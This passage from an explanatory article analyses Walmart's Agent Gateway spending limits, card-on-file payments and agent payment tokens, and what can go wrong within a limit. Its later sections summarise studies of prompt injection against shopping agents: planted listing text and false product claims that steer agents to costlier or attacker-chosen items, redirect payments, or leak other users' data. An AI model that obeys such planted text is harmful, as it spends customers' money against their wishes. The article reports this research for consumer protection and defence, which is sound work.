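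Using both kinds of limit closes most of this gap. With limits of $100 per order and $400 per month, an agent could still split the $180 cart, but it could not spend more than $400 that month. In general, the most it could spend is the smaller of n × L and B times the number of months.

Each profile also has its own limit. Three agents with $100 limits can spend $300 in total, or $300 each time all three place an order if the limit applies per order. Walmart has not announced a combined limit for a customer's agents. This hardly matters while Muse is the only agent with a profile, but a customer who tries several assistants next year could raise the total they can spend without changing any individual limit.

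### What has to count toward the limit

All of these formulas depend on Walmart comparing the limit with the customer's final charge. That is difficult in a grocery business, where the final charge can differ from the total at checkout. Walmart has promised to show applicable fees before a purchase, but showing a fee doesn't mean it counts toward the limit. Accounts of the announcement and the launch include no rule for the other items below.

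**Tax, delivery and tips.** Suppose an agent with a $100 limit chooses $88 of groceries. Tax adds $3, delivery $8 and the driver's tip $9, so the customer pays $108. The order passes if Walmart checks only the price of the goods and fails if it checks the total. Tips need particular care because they have no natural maximum. If the agent could set the tip and tips didn't count toward the limit, a mistyped $90 tip would pass however low the limit was.

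An order can end up costing more than the shop estimated at checkout. A customer may order three pounds of chicken and get a package that weighs 3.4 pounds, or a replacement for a sold-out product may cost more. With a $100 limit, an order estimated at $98 could therefore pass the check and end at $103. The shop can prevent this by adding a margin to its estimate when it checks the limit. Otherwise it has to check again before charging and, if the total is over the limit, ask the customer, leave something out or cover the difference.

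**Pending charges.** When a customer orders online, the shop usually asks the bank to reserve the money (an authorization) and collects it once the goods are ready. If a monthly limit counted only collected money, an agent with a $200 budget could place three $90 orders in an hour, because Walmart would not yet have collected anything. Counting both the authorization and the final charge would count each order twice, so a single $90 order would use up $180 of the budget.

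If an agent has spent $80 of a $200 budget and submits two $110 orders at the same moment, two copies of Walmart's software might each read the remaining balance as $120 and accept the order, bringing the total to $300. Programmers call this a race condition. The usual remedy is to check the balance and deduct the order's price in one step that no other order can interrupt.

The shop can solve the last three problems by setting aside the highest likely total when the agent places an order, then replacing that figure with the actual charge when it collects the money. The amount left to spend is the budget minus completed charges and the sums set aside for open orders. In the example, the shop might set aside $115 for the first $110 order to allow for weighed items. That would leave $5, so the second order would fail.

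**Refunds.** Suppose an agent with a $200 monthly budget buys a $150 coffee maker, and the customer returns it because it's too tall for the kitchen counter. If the refund restores the budget, the agent can buy a replacement the same month, but the customer may have $300 tied up until the first refund arrives. If the refund does not restore the budget, total purchases stay below $200, and the customer has to approve the replacement or raise the limit. The second rule protects the customer more, but the first is more convenient for a household that often returns things.

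A coffee subscription at $30 a month costs $360 over a year, but a $50 per-order limit would not stop an agent from setting it up because each delivery is under the limit. A monthly budget would count the later deliveries if the shop treats them as the agent's purchases. The safest design would require the customer to approve any commitment to future payments, however small the first one is. Until Walmart explains how it treats repeat deliveries, a customer can tell the agent to make only one-time purchases and can occasionally check the account for subscriptions.

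### Why Walmart's limit is stronger than an instruction to the agent

A customer can also tell the agent to spend no more than $100. This is easy and works with any shop, but the agent has to interpret the budget, remember it and apply it correctly every time. It may leave out tax, lose track of a monthly total over several conversations, or decide that a better product justifies spending $104. A prompt injection could also lead it to overspend. For example, a product description could claim that a $40 rebate will bring a $130 item under budget.

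A limit on Walmart's server does not depend on the agent's judgment. When the agent submits an order, the server compares the total with the stored limit. If the total is too high, the server refuses the order or checks with the customer. The false rebate would not affect this check, because the server uses its own price of $130. The limit also applies if the agent has forgotten the budget.

The payments company Circle takes this approach with its digital wallets for AI agents, which hold currencies such as USDC, a token designed to be worth one dollar. Circle's own service rejects any request that exceeds the wallet's limit. According to its documentation, an agent can transfer up to 100 USDC per month unless the owner sets a different limit, whereas Walmart's announcement gave no period for its limit. Limits can also be built into the payment method itself. For example, the digital wallet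 Link has a spending limit that can vary with the agent and the customer's purchase behavior.

The server's check works only if the agent places its orders through the gateway, because the limit does not cover browser agents, and only if the agent cannot raise the limit itself. In the launch instructions, the customer sets the limit while shopping with Muse, but it is unclear whether they enter the number on a Walmart page or in Muse. If Muse passes the number on, a misunderstanding could set the limit at $500 instead of $50. Customers can catch such a mistake by checking the stored limit in their Walmart account after the first order.

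An instruction is still useful for restrictions that a single number can't express. The customer might tell the agent to spend at most $85 on the weekly shop, with no more than $15 of it on snacks, and set Walmart's limit at $100. If the agent miscounts, the order can exceed the $85 budget by at most $15.

Tests of shopping agents are of limited use for estimating how often the instruction alone would fail. In WebShop, a benchmark that Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton published in 2022, an agent searches a simulated shop for a product with certain features and options below a given price. If the agent buys the right type of product, its score is the share of these requirements that the product meets. When a request names two features, one color and a maximum price, an agent that misses only the price scores 3 out of 4, the same as one that misses only the color. The average score therefore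 does not show how often agents overspend.

ShoppingBench, from 2025, is more relevant because some of its tasks require the agent to apply a discount voucher and stay within a budget. GPT-4.1, which is much weaker than the models of late 2026, completed fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks. An agent can also fail by choosing the wrong product, so the failure rate doesn't measure overspending. A more useful test for customers would offer a tempting product slightly above the budget, add tax and delivery at checkout, and count how often the agent bought it anyway. KBY Technologies would like Walmart to publish figures on agents' mistakes. Those figures would be even more useful because they would come from real orders.

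### How to pick an amount

A household can start with the amounts charged to its card for past orders, including tax, delivery and tip, because the limit may cover all of these. Suppose the last ten weekly orders cost between $78 and $94. A per-order limit of $100 would allow all of them and leave a little room for price rises. A $200 limit would not reduce the number of approvals needed in an ordinary week, but it would double what a faulty agent could spend on an order.

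With a monthly limit, the same household would need a budget of 5 × $94, or $470, because some months have five Saturdays. If the customer multiplied by four and set $380, the agent would stop at the fifth order in those months. In the worst case, the agent could spend the full $470 on the day before a reset and again on the day of the reset, for a total of $940 in two days.

If the screen does not state the period, the customer can test it by setting the limit at $50 and having the agent make two ordinary $30 purchases on the same day. If both go through, the limit probably applies per order. If Walmart stops the second or asks for approval, it is probably adding the orders together, and another $30 order the next day can help show whether the total resets daily. The test is inconclusive because Walmart may ask for extra confirmation even within the limit, and a budget that counts only collected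 payments could let both orders through before the first is charged. If doubt remains, the safer assumption is that the limit applies per order, since that allows the most spending.

The customer then needs to consider how long a problem could go unnoticed. Someone who checks the account every Sunday could miss up to seven days of orders. An agent that works properly and orders once a week would spend at most $100 in that time, but a faulty agent that ordered every day could place seven orders totaling $700.

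It helps to decide in advance how much money the household could do without while it sorts out returns. Dividing that amount by the spending limit, and then by the number of orders a faulty agent might place each day, gives the longest safe interval between checks. For $300, a $100 limit and one order a day, the interval is three days. For four orders a day, it is less than a day, and no realistic checking routine would be enough. Order emails or phone notifications help more in that case, if Walmart sends them for the agent's orders and the customer reads them.

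When the result is impractical, the customer can lower the limit, but not below the cost of a usual order. A household that spends $94 a week gains nothing from a $40 limit if every grocery order then needs approval, and it would do as well to stay in approval mode. So would people whose orders vary widely, because a limit high enough for both a $25 order and a $240 order gives the agent far more freedom than the small order needs.

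For everyone else, it makes sense to start with a low limit. If Walmart stops an ordinary order, the customer can see that the limit is too small and raise it by $10 or $20, but they get no similar warning that a limit is too large until something goes wrong. The customer also needs to review the limit when the household's shopping changes, such as after a baby arrives or the holidays end, and after any single purchase for which they raised it.

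## How the card number stays hidden from the agent

Walmart gives agents no access to the customer's card information. If an agent had the card number, a spending limit at Walmart would offer little protection, because the agent could use the card at any other shop. Walmart has not published a technical description of how it charges for an agent's order, but its statements are consistent with a design in which the card stays in the customer's account, the agent sends Walmart an order, and Walmart charges the card.

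A customer types in a card number for a first purchase, and the shop stores it as a "card on file" so that later purchases take one click. The click sends only an instruction to buy, so an agent can send it without having the card number.

Radar Digital's *Walmart announces Agent Gateway for shopping with AI* (2026) reports that agents cannot change "saved payment methods", which suggests that Walmart charges a card already in the account. Further evidence comes from Walmart's app inside ChatGPT, which, according to Retail Dive, takes shoppers out of the chat and into a Walmart environment to link their accounts and pay. Walmart could instead give the agent a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only under set conditions. That would also hide the number, but it would add a step for no obvious benefit, since Walmart would both issue the token and accept it at checkout.

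### One order, from the agent to the bank

Suppose a customer with a $100 limit asks Muse for dog food, and the order comes to $34. Muse sends the gateway the product, quantity and delivery choice, along with the access token it received after the customer signed in. The gateway uses the token to find the customer's account and the agent's profile, and Walmart compares the $34 with the limit. Walmart has announced the gateway, the profile and the limit, but the order of these steps, and everything that follows, is an inference from how online shops usually take cards.

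Walmart's payment system looks up the saved card and sends a request for $34 to the bank that handles Walmart's card payments. That bank passes the request to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which uses the first digits of the number to find the bank that issued the card. The customer's bank checks that the card is valid, that enough credit remains and that the purchase doesn't look fraudulent. It sends its answer back along the same route within a few seconds, and Walmart tells Muse whether the order went through.

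| Party | What it receives | What it does not receive | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | the customer's request, products, prices, the result of the order | the card number | Walmart's statements |
| Agent Gateway | the order and the access token | the card number, which it doesn't need | inference |
| Walmart's payment system | the saved card and the total | the customer's conversation with Muse | inference |
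| Card network | the card number or a substitute, the amount, the shop's name | normally, the list of products | inference |
| Customer's bank | the same payment details, which it matches to the customer's account | the list of products, and probably the fact that an agent placed the order | inference |

In this design, the bank receives an ordinary Walmart charge, so it could not tell the agent's purchases from the customer's own. Only the Walmart account would show which purchases the agent made; the card statement would not. The bank also could not apply a special rule to agents, such as declining their purchases above $50.

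Walmart's restriction covers only the information Walmart holds. The agent's maker still gets a customer's card number if the customer types it into a chat with the agent or has saved the card with that company for another purpose. Customers don't need to do either to shop through the gateway.

Companies that make agents may also prefer not to have the card number. Companies that handle card numbers have to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, and prove that they do. OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce*, a guide for shops that want to sell through ChatGPT, warns that some ways of connecting involve handling card data and will probably bring a shop under the standard. A company whose agent only sends orders to Walmart avoids that work.

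### Which card Walmart charges

The ban on changing payment methods stops an agent from adding a card, which protects other people as well as the customer. Thieves who buy lists of stolen card numbers often test them with small purchases to see which still work, and an agent that could add cards would let them run those tests through a stranger's account.

Which card the agent charges is less clear when an account holds several. "Changing saved payment methods" could mean only editing the list of cards, or it could also include choosing a different card from the list. Walmart most likely charges the default card, so customers should check which card that is before the agent's first order. Someone who once made a joint debit card the default for a single purchase, for example, may not want an agent to spend money set aside for rent.

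### A leaked card number and a leaked access token

Hiding the card number prevents thieves from stealing it from the agent or the agent's maker, but they can still misuse the agent's permission. Anyone who takes control of the agent, or steals its access token and gets the gateway to accept it, can place orders at Walmart without learning the number.

The possible losses differ, however. A thief with a card number can try it at any online shop that takes the card. Many shops also ask for the expiry date and the three-digit security code, but a thief who copied the number from a checkout form probably has those too. The thief can spend up to C, the credit left on the card. An access token works only at Walmart and perhaps Sam's Club. With a per-order limit of L, a thief who uses the token to place n orders can spend at most n × L, and never more than C, because Walmart charges the same card.

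If the card has $6,000 of credit and each order is limited to $100, a thief would need 60 orders to steal as much with the token as with the card number. If the customer has to approve every order, the thief gets nothing unless the customer approves one by mistake. These are the maximum losses before the customer recovers any money.

A leaked token is also easier to deal with than a leaked card number. The customer can revoke one agent's access and keep the card, rather than wait for the bank to issue a new one and then update it with the phone company, the streaming service and everyone else who charges it. If the maker of an agent lost a million tokens in a breach, Walmart could in principle cancel all of them at once.

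A stolen token is worse than a stolen card number in two ways. Banks look for purchases that don't fit a customer's habits, so a $90 charge from a shop the customer uses every week is unlikely to stand out. A thief with a working token might also be able to look up the customer's usual Walmart products and learn something about the household, which a card number doesn't reveal.

### Shared payment tokens from Stripe and OpenAI

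A card on file works only at shops where the customer has an account. An agent that compares ten shops may find the cheapest kettle at one where the customer has never bought anything. Payment companies have therefore developed ways to attach limits to the payment itself.

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard for purchases through AI agents. According to OpenAI's guide, ChatGPT collects the customer's card details, and OpenAI sends them to the shop's payment provider with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The provider returns a payment token, and OpenAI passes it to the shop, which uses it to charge the customer.

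The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* specification also ties each token to one merchant and one checkout session, so a stolen token would be useless at another shop. So far, the specification supports only one-time use. Requests can include a key that lets OpenAI retry a failed request without creating a second token, which guards against duplicate payments that an agent's error might otherwise cause.

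Stripe calls its version a shared payment token. The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* has a $10 maximum and expires 24 hours after its creation. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* shows that the shop can see the card's brand, expiry date and last four digits, but not the full number. Shops may also receive risk scores, including one for the likelihood that a bot is using the card. Although the tokens are made for bots, this score may help a shop notice software that no customer authorized.

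Walmart has the card number and keeps it from the agent, whereas a shared payment token keeps it from the shop. The agent's company collects the card details and stores them in its own Stripe account. The details don't have to reach the AI model, since the company can collect them in an ordinary form outside the chat. But the customer has to trust that company with the card.

The amount also serves a different purpose, which is to prevent the shop from charging more than the agreed price. In Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent sets the maximum to match the total of the transaction. If the agent puts a $400 coat in the cart when the customer wanted a $40 one, the token's maximum will be $400. A customer who wants to restrain the agent therefore needs another limit. The wallet Stripe introduced for agents in April 2026 offers one by letting users set constraints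 on the tokens, according to Vaughn, who also noted that no adoption data were available.

Stripe enforces the token's limit when the shop tries to collect. The billing software company Lago tells its customers that it doesn't check tokens beforehand and that a payment fails if the token is invalid, expired or exhausted. A token that allowed repeated charges up to a total of $90 would presumably cover three $30 coffee deliveries, and the fourth charge would fail. This would also limit total spending on subscriptions whose individual charges stay below a per-order limit.

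OpenAI built this system for Instant Checkout, which let people pay without leaving ChatGPT. Retail Dive reports that OpenAI found the first version too inflexible and now lets merchants use their own checkouts. The tokens remain in use elsewhere. The payment company Adyen supports the same specification, and Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported in March that Affirm and Klarna, which let shoppers pay in installments, were using Stripe's tokens to receive payment methods from agents.

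### Signed mandates in Google's protocol

A valid card number does not show whether the customer agreed to a particular purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, adds evidence of that agreement through mandates, which are digital documents with a cryptographic signature. The customer's device signs a mandate with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since.

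In the protocol's first version, a customer who is present at the purchase signs a cart mandate with the exact items and price. A customer who wants the agent to buy something later signs an intent mandate, which describes the goods and sets conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry time. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present. The bank probably lacks this information when Walmart charges a card on file.

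Suppose a customer signs an intent mandate for running shoes in size 9, at no more than $120, by Friday. If a prompt injection leads the agent to order a $300 watch, the cart won't match the mandate, and the agent can't change the mandate without invalidating the signature. But the shop, the bank, or the company that holds the customer's card details still has to compare the cart with the mandate and refuse the order.

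A signed document also doesn't record how many times it has been used. If the agent sent the same mandate to two shops, each could correctly conclude that its $110 pair of shoes met the conditions, and the customer would get two pairs. Preventing this requires a company that handles both payments and has a record that the customer wanted only one pair.

Biometric Update reports that Walmart helped Google develop the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for shopping by agent that works with AP2. OnePay, a financial-services company backed by Walmart, has also joined Google's payment effort. According to eMarketer, OnePay will help Google's agents define spending limits, permitted merchants, and controls on reuse, which might prevent duplicate purchases. Neither report connects these limits with Agent Profiles, so a limit set in one system may not apply in the other.

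### Visa's and Mastercard's tokens for agents

Card networks already replace card numbers with tokens in phone payments. The shop receives the token, which looks like a card number, and the network translates it into the real number before asking the bank for the money. Visa and Mastercard have extended this method to agents.

In 2025, Mastercard described its Agentic Tokens as credentials that an agent uses within permissions and limits the customer sets, even for recurring payments. Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before the agent can pay. According to Digital Transactions, the token fits into a checkout form's ordinary card fields and comes with a code that changes, so a shop doesn't need new software to accept it. Citi and US Bank cardholders could use the system first, and Mastercard planned to extend it to all its US cardholders by mid-November 2025.

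In American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, Viraj Gupta, a head of product at Stripe, explains that Stripe gets a token from Visa or Mastercard that covers only what the customer intends to buy, then passes it to the agent. The token works with any seller that takes payments from agents. The card network translates the token, verifies it and handles the authorization.

Every payment passes through the network, so it could enforce a total across shops. If a customer allowed $150 for a child's birthday, the network could subtract $60 spent on a toy at one retailer before approving decorations at another. Gupta and Mastercard do not specify whether customers can set such a total or only a limit on each purchase. The network normally receives the price and the shop but not the products, so it could not distinguish a toy from a bottle of whiskey bought at the same supermarket.

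### Virtual cards

A virtual card is an extra card number that a bank or payment company creates for a particular use. It draws on the customer's ordinary account or a prepaid balance, and the agent can type it into any checkout form. The issuer can set a spending limit, a list of permitted merchants and an expiry date, and it declines any charge that fails one of these conditions.

*AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October 2026 FIS became the first major payments processor to publicly recommend virtual cards made for agents, with spending limits and lists of permitted merchants. Banks have reason to favor these cards because they let an agent pay without accessing a bank account. Cross also reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab are blocking unauthorized agents from moving customers' money.

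Here the agent does see a card number, and the number can leak. A thief who found a virtual card with $60 left, valid until Sunday at two named grocery chains, could buy $60 of groceries. But the main card would be safe, and the customer could cancel the virtual one without updating any other payments.

A virtual card can also limit the spending of a browser agent, which has no Agent Profile and therefore no Walmart limit. The agent should check out as a guest or use an account with no other saved cards, because in the customer's usual account it may be able to select a different card and avoid the virtual card's limit.

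### Limits across several retailers

| Design | Who sets the limit | Who enforces it | Can one limit cover several retailers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Profile with a card on file | the customer | Walmart | No, only Walmart and perhaps Sam's Club |
| Shared payment token | usually the agent's company, to match the order | the payment provider | No, each token is for one seller |
| AP2 mandate | the customer, by signing | the shop, bank or wallet that checks it | Yes, if one company counts all the orders |
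| Visa or Mastercard agent token | the customer | the card network, with the bank | Yes in principle |
| Virtual card | the customer or the card's issuer | the card's issuer | Yes |

Walmart can count only the orders it receives. If a customer lets Muse spend $100 at Walmart and $100 at each of two other shops, the agent can spend $300 in total, and none of the shops will know about the spending at the others. EconoTimes reports that the gateway serves both Walmart and Sam's Club, but not whether a $100 limit covers them together or allows $100 at each.

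A customer can set one limit across several shops by saving the same virtual card at every shop where the agent buys. If the card has a cap of $400 a month, the issuer would decline any payment that took the total above $400, whichever shop requested it. Even if Walmart's own $100 limit turns out to apply to each order, which is still unclear, the agent cannot spend more than $400 in a month.

The arrangement works only if Walmart charges the agent's orders to the virtual card and not to another card in the account. The customer can make the virtual card the default, but then has to select a different card for personal purchases or share the $400 with the agent. The card also needs more left on it than the price of the groceries, because a shop may reserve more than the final price. With $95 left, a $90 order could fail if the shop tried to reserve $100, and the customer might not find out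 until the groceries failed to arrive.

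## What can still go wrong within the limit

Walmart's controls check which agent is placing an order, how much the order costs and whether the agent is trying to change the payment method. They don't check whether the customer wanted the product. If an agent with a $50 limit orders the wrong thing for $45, neither these checks nor hiding the card number will stop the purchase.

The agent may misread the request, choose badly among similar products, or rely on a false claim in a seller's listing. Someone who has broken into the customer's account with the agent's maker could also instruct the agent to buy things. The spending limit reduces the money lost to each of these failures, but it prevents few of them.

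### The agent misreads the request

Suppose a customer asks for a black ink cartridge, and the agent orders one that fits the printer the household replaced last spring. The cartridge costs $32, comes from a well-known brand and goes to the right address.

Agents rarely fail when a request states exactly what the customer wants. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop and told agents to buy a product within a budget, in a certain color or from a certain brand. Only one product on each page met the requirement. The team ran each task 50 times per product category, shuffling the products each time. The newest models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, almost never chose the wrong product. Models have improved a great deal since, so such mistakes should now be even rarer.

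The test did not include requests like the one for ink, where the customer leaves out the printer's model and the agent has to guess or ask. In its new terms, quoted in Futurism's *Damaged Goods*, Target does not guarantee that an agent "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances", and it advises customers to review their orders regularly.

A $50 spending limit would stop an order for ten printer cartridges at $320, but not an order for a single wrong cartridge. As with a refrigerator filter, approval mode helps only if the customer knows which model fits. The agent's order record shows the mistake the same day, but a customer who only glances at it may not notice until the old cartridge runs out weeks later, perhaps too late for a return. Naming the printer in the request avoids the problem.

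### The agent chooses badly among similar products

An agent can understand a request and still buy a worse or more expensive product than necessary. In their main experiment, Allouah and colleagues gave three models pages that each listed eight products of one type, such as toothpastes or office lamps. They generated 500 pages for each of eight categories, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. This let them separate the effect of each feature from the appeal of the product itself.

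They summarized the agents' choices with a statistical model that gives each product a score, U. The probability that the agent picks product j is:

P(j) = e^U(j) / [e^U(1) + e^U(2) + … + e^U(8)]

For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.224 to the score, while the price lowered it by 1.623 times its natural logarithm. A seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could therefore charge about 2.1 times as much (e^(1.224/1.623)) without making the agent less likely to buy it. The agent would be as likely to buy a lamp for $45 in the top row as for $21 in the bottom row, and a $50 limit would allow both. The top row offset almost as large a price increase with GPT-4.1, but only about 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

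Badges also strongly affected which products the agents chose. For a product with a 10% chance of being chosen, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge raised that chance to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. The shop's own endorsements therefore give it considerable influence over what agents buy.

The effects persisted when the agents received a ranked list of product data instead of a web page, which is probably closer to what the Agent Gateway sends. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When the researchers also told them to prioritize price, price influenced their choices more and the badge less, although position still mattered. It therefore makes sense for customers who care mainly about price to tell the agent so.

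Agents can also decide too early. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study by Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), customers' agents negotiated with agents for restaurants and contractors in a simulated market. The customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 also reduced the value that customers got from their purchases, by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, but by only 4% with GPT-4o. The preference for early offers probably matters less inside Walmart's gateway, which can return several products together, than when an agent contacts several shops and one answers faster.

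These results are all for 2025 models. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared five models with data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents searched more widely than people did, and a low position did less to reduce a product's chance of being inspected. Position influenced the final choice mainly when the models used less reasoning effort. This is encouraging, but an agent's maker may choose a low reasoning setting to save money, and the customer may have no way to tell. ABxLab, a project at the MIT Media Lab, ran over 80,000 shopping experiments with 17 models and found that product order, ratings, prices and persuasive nudges largely determined the models' choices.

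Neither the approval request nor the order record would show that the agent passed over a better product. To notice this, the customer has to occasionally search Walmart's app for the same kind of product and compare the results with what the agent bought.

### A seller's text steers the agent

A seller can influence an agent with a truthful listing that Walmart would have no reason to object to. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, and told it not to invent features. They compared the agent's choices in 200 trials before the change and 200 after it. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of three to six percentage points, depending on the shopping model. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but the most successful one added almost 24 points.

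Evidence on cruder persuasion is mixed. In Magentic Marketplace, invented awards and reviews had little effect on the strongest models of 2025, but weaker models were vulnerable, and planted instructions often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest business. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes a 126,000-conversation experiment in which classic persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, raised three leading models' compliance with requests from 35% to 51%. But that experiment tested safety rules, not product choices.

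The most detailed tests of dishonest listings concern Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which signed mandates record what the customer authorized. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) asked an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash for outdoor basketball shoes. With ordinary listings, the agent never ranked an unexpected product first in ten trials. When a listing contained planted text, the agent ranked the attacker's product first in all ten trials, and in six the result clearly contradicted the request. The signatures remained valid because the planted text had changed the ranking before anyone signed. Ten trials of one task on a 2025 model show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed in other shops.

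In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested newer models with a less obvious attack. They added one false factual claim to a listing, with no instruction to the agent, and counted how often the agent then recommended the more expensive of two suitable products. Training an agent to ignore instructions in listings does not help against this attack, because a false claim looks like any other product information.

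| Models | Share of cases in which the false claim succeeded |
|---|---|
| 17 Google models | 23% to 73% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 41% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 1% |

Claude Opus 5 checked the claim with the seller, declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand, or suggested a third product. Choosing a more capable model does not by itself give a customer the same protection, since Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the more expensive product in 67% of cases.

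The researchers also tested Google's consumer assistant. It rejected the false claim in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all 12 trials when the assistant fetched a web page containing it. In 12 trials with a page that lacked the claim, the assistant never recommended the more expensive product. The difference is large, though based on few trials, and it matters because shopping agents normally fetch listings themselves.

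Louck and colleagues then tried to catch the attack after the agent had filled the cart. Checks for altered prices, extra items and the wrong payee passed all 68 affected carts tested, because each contained a real product at its displayed price. Under a different rule, the customer had to confirm whenever the agent chose something more expensive than the cheapest suitable product. This rule flagged all 68 carts but also interrupted 16 of 24 honest purchases in which the more expensive product was the right one.

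The other eight honest purchases went through without a question because the customer had stated a budget, which the rule treats as permission to spend that much. An agent misled into buying a more expensive product within the budget would not have to ask either, and Walmart's limit has the same weakness.

A tight limit solves part of this problem. In another of the team's tests, a limit equal to the requested price stopped all 534 orders with inflated charges and all 567 with more expensive substitutes. But it let through all 597 orders with an unrequested extra item, because the extra did not change the total. For a single purchase, a limit just above the expected price is therefore much safer than a generous one. It is less useful for groceries, where a $100 limit on the whole order can easily let one overpriced item through.

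It is unclear whether Walmart's gateway uses AP2, but the false claim also works without it. It succeeded in 30 of 30 trials on one unrelated agent system and 29 of 30 on another, with no failures in the control trials. An agent is exposed whenever it reads sellers' text and chooses for the customer. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that valid signatures alone in AP2's newer version do not ensure that an order reflects what the customer wanted. It identified 48 threats, eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment.

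In approval mode, the customer may see an unfamiliar seller or an unexpectedly high price and refuse. But the agent may repeat the false claim when it explains its choice, so the customer should check the cheaper product in Walmart's app before agreeing. The agent itself can also be persuasive. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarizes two experiments with 2,012 people in which a persuasive AI assistant got substantially more of them to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. The researchers found no significant drop in how often people preferred keeping the book to receiving a dollar, so they may not have ended up with books they valued less.

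### Someone else gives the agent orders

If a thief signs in to the customer's Muse account, Muse may treat the thief's requests as the customer's. Walmart then receives a valid access token and an ordinary order. The same could happen to many customers at once if someone broke into the agent maker's systems.

An attacker may not need the customer's password if the agent confuses one user with another. Debi and colleagues posed as a dishonest user and obtained another user's stored data in two of ten trials. Louck and colleagues planted text in a listing and got a small Google model to retrieve another user's payment details in 90% of cases. Those details were labels such as a card's brand and last four digits, so the attacker could not have paid with them elsewhere. Walmart's design protects better against this leak because it gives the agent no card details.

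The hidden card number and the spending limit reduce the possible loss, as they do with a stolen access token. Approval mode can prevent the loss, unless the approval request appears in Muse, where the thief could also approve the order.

Walmart's separate record or an order email would show the customer any orders they never requested. The conversation in the agent's app is less reliable evidence, because an intruder may be able to delete it. Once an agent can spend money, its account needs a unique password and two-step sign-in, like the Walmart account.

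### Small purchases that can do serious harm

A $40 gift card counts the same toward a spending limit as $40 of paper towels. But a digital gift card can be delivered without a street address, someone with the code can often spend it within minutes, and the customer may have nothing to return. Gift cards would therefore be particularly useful to a thief who controls an agent.

Medicines can do harm at much lower prices. Many cold remedies contain acetaminophen, the active ingredient in Tylenol, and taking two of them together may exceed the safe dose. An agent that replaces a sold-out cold remedy with a similar one could cause this with a $9 purchase. For prescription medicines, a pharmacy also has to check the prescription, but an agent could still reorder one that a doctor has since told the patient to stop taking.

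The person using the agent may not be the account holder, which matters for alcohol and other age-restricted goods. A teenager with access to a parent's phone could ask the agent for wine, and Walmart would see an order from an adult's account. The spending limit can't prevent this, because a bottle may cost $12, but an identity check at the door can stop the delivery.

A thief who changes the delivery address can steal an ordinary order. An agent can also reveal something private by using the wrong address, for example by sending a pregnancy test to the customer's parents because theirs was the last address used. Restricting the agent to the customer's home address would prevent such mistakes and make physical goods much less attractive to a thief. Store pickup would need a similar restriction on who may collect the order.

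An agent could also buy a counterfeit or unsafe product from a marketplace seller, such as a cheap charger or car part from an unknown company. MediaPost's *Walmart Defines Agent Shopping In Move Toward AI-Driven Retail* (2026) reports that the gateway and terms will let consumers shop across Walmart's websites and its marketplace, so agents can apparently buy from outside sellers as well as from Walmart itself.

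Press accounts of Walmart's agent terms mention no exclusion for gift cards, medicines, age-restricted goods or new delivery addresses. The full terms or the gateway's software may contain one, so customers should check before they set a limit. They can also tell the agent never to buy such goods or ship to a new address without asking. The instruction helps prevent mistakes, but an intruder could withdraw it.

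### A $45 order under a $50 limit

Suppose a customer with a $50 limit asks Muse for a laptop charger. A suitable one costs $29, but after reading a false claim in a listing, Muse buys a $45 charger from a marketplace seller the customer has never heard of. The charger doesn't supply enough power for the laptop.

| Control | What happens | Does it stop the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in and access token | Walmart confirms that the customer authorized Muse | No |
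| Spending limit | Walmart compares the order with $50 | No, unless tax or delivery counts and takes the total above $50 |
| Extra confirmation | Walmart may ask the customer, but its criteria are unknown | Perhaps |
| Ban on changing the payment method | Muse uses the card already in the account | No |
| Hidden card number | Muse never receives the number | No |
| Customer's bank | The bank receives an ordinary charge from Walmart | Almost certainly not |
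| Agent terms | Muse must stay within the shopper's intent, but Walmart can't see the conversation | No |
| Approval mode, if the customer chose it | The customer can refuse the order | Perhaps, if the request shows the product and seller |
| Separate order record | The customer can find the charger listed under Muse | No, but it may reveal the mistake before delivery |

Only approval mode gives the customer a reliable chance to refuse, and even then they have to know how much power the laptop needs. A $35 limit would also have stopped this order while allowing the $29 charger, if tax and delivery came to less than $6. But the customer would have had to look up the price of a charger first, which is part of the work they wanted the agent to do.

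The customer has spent $45 and now also needs the $29 charger, so they are $74 out of pocket until any refund arrives. If the charger is badly made and damages the laptop, the loss could be many times the spending limit.

### Whether a low limit makes errors cheap

Supporters of spending limits can reply that a customer who chose a $50 limit accepted the risk of losing $45. People also buy the wrong charger themselves, and an agent that makes one such mistake a year may still save enough time to be worth having. This is a good argument for a single order of ordinary goods.

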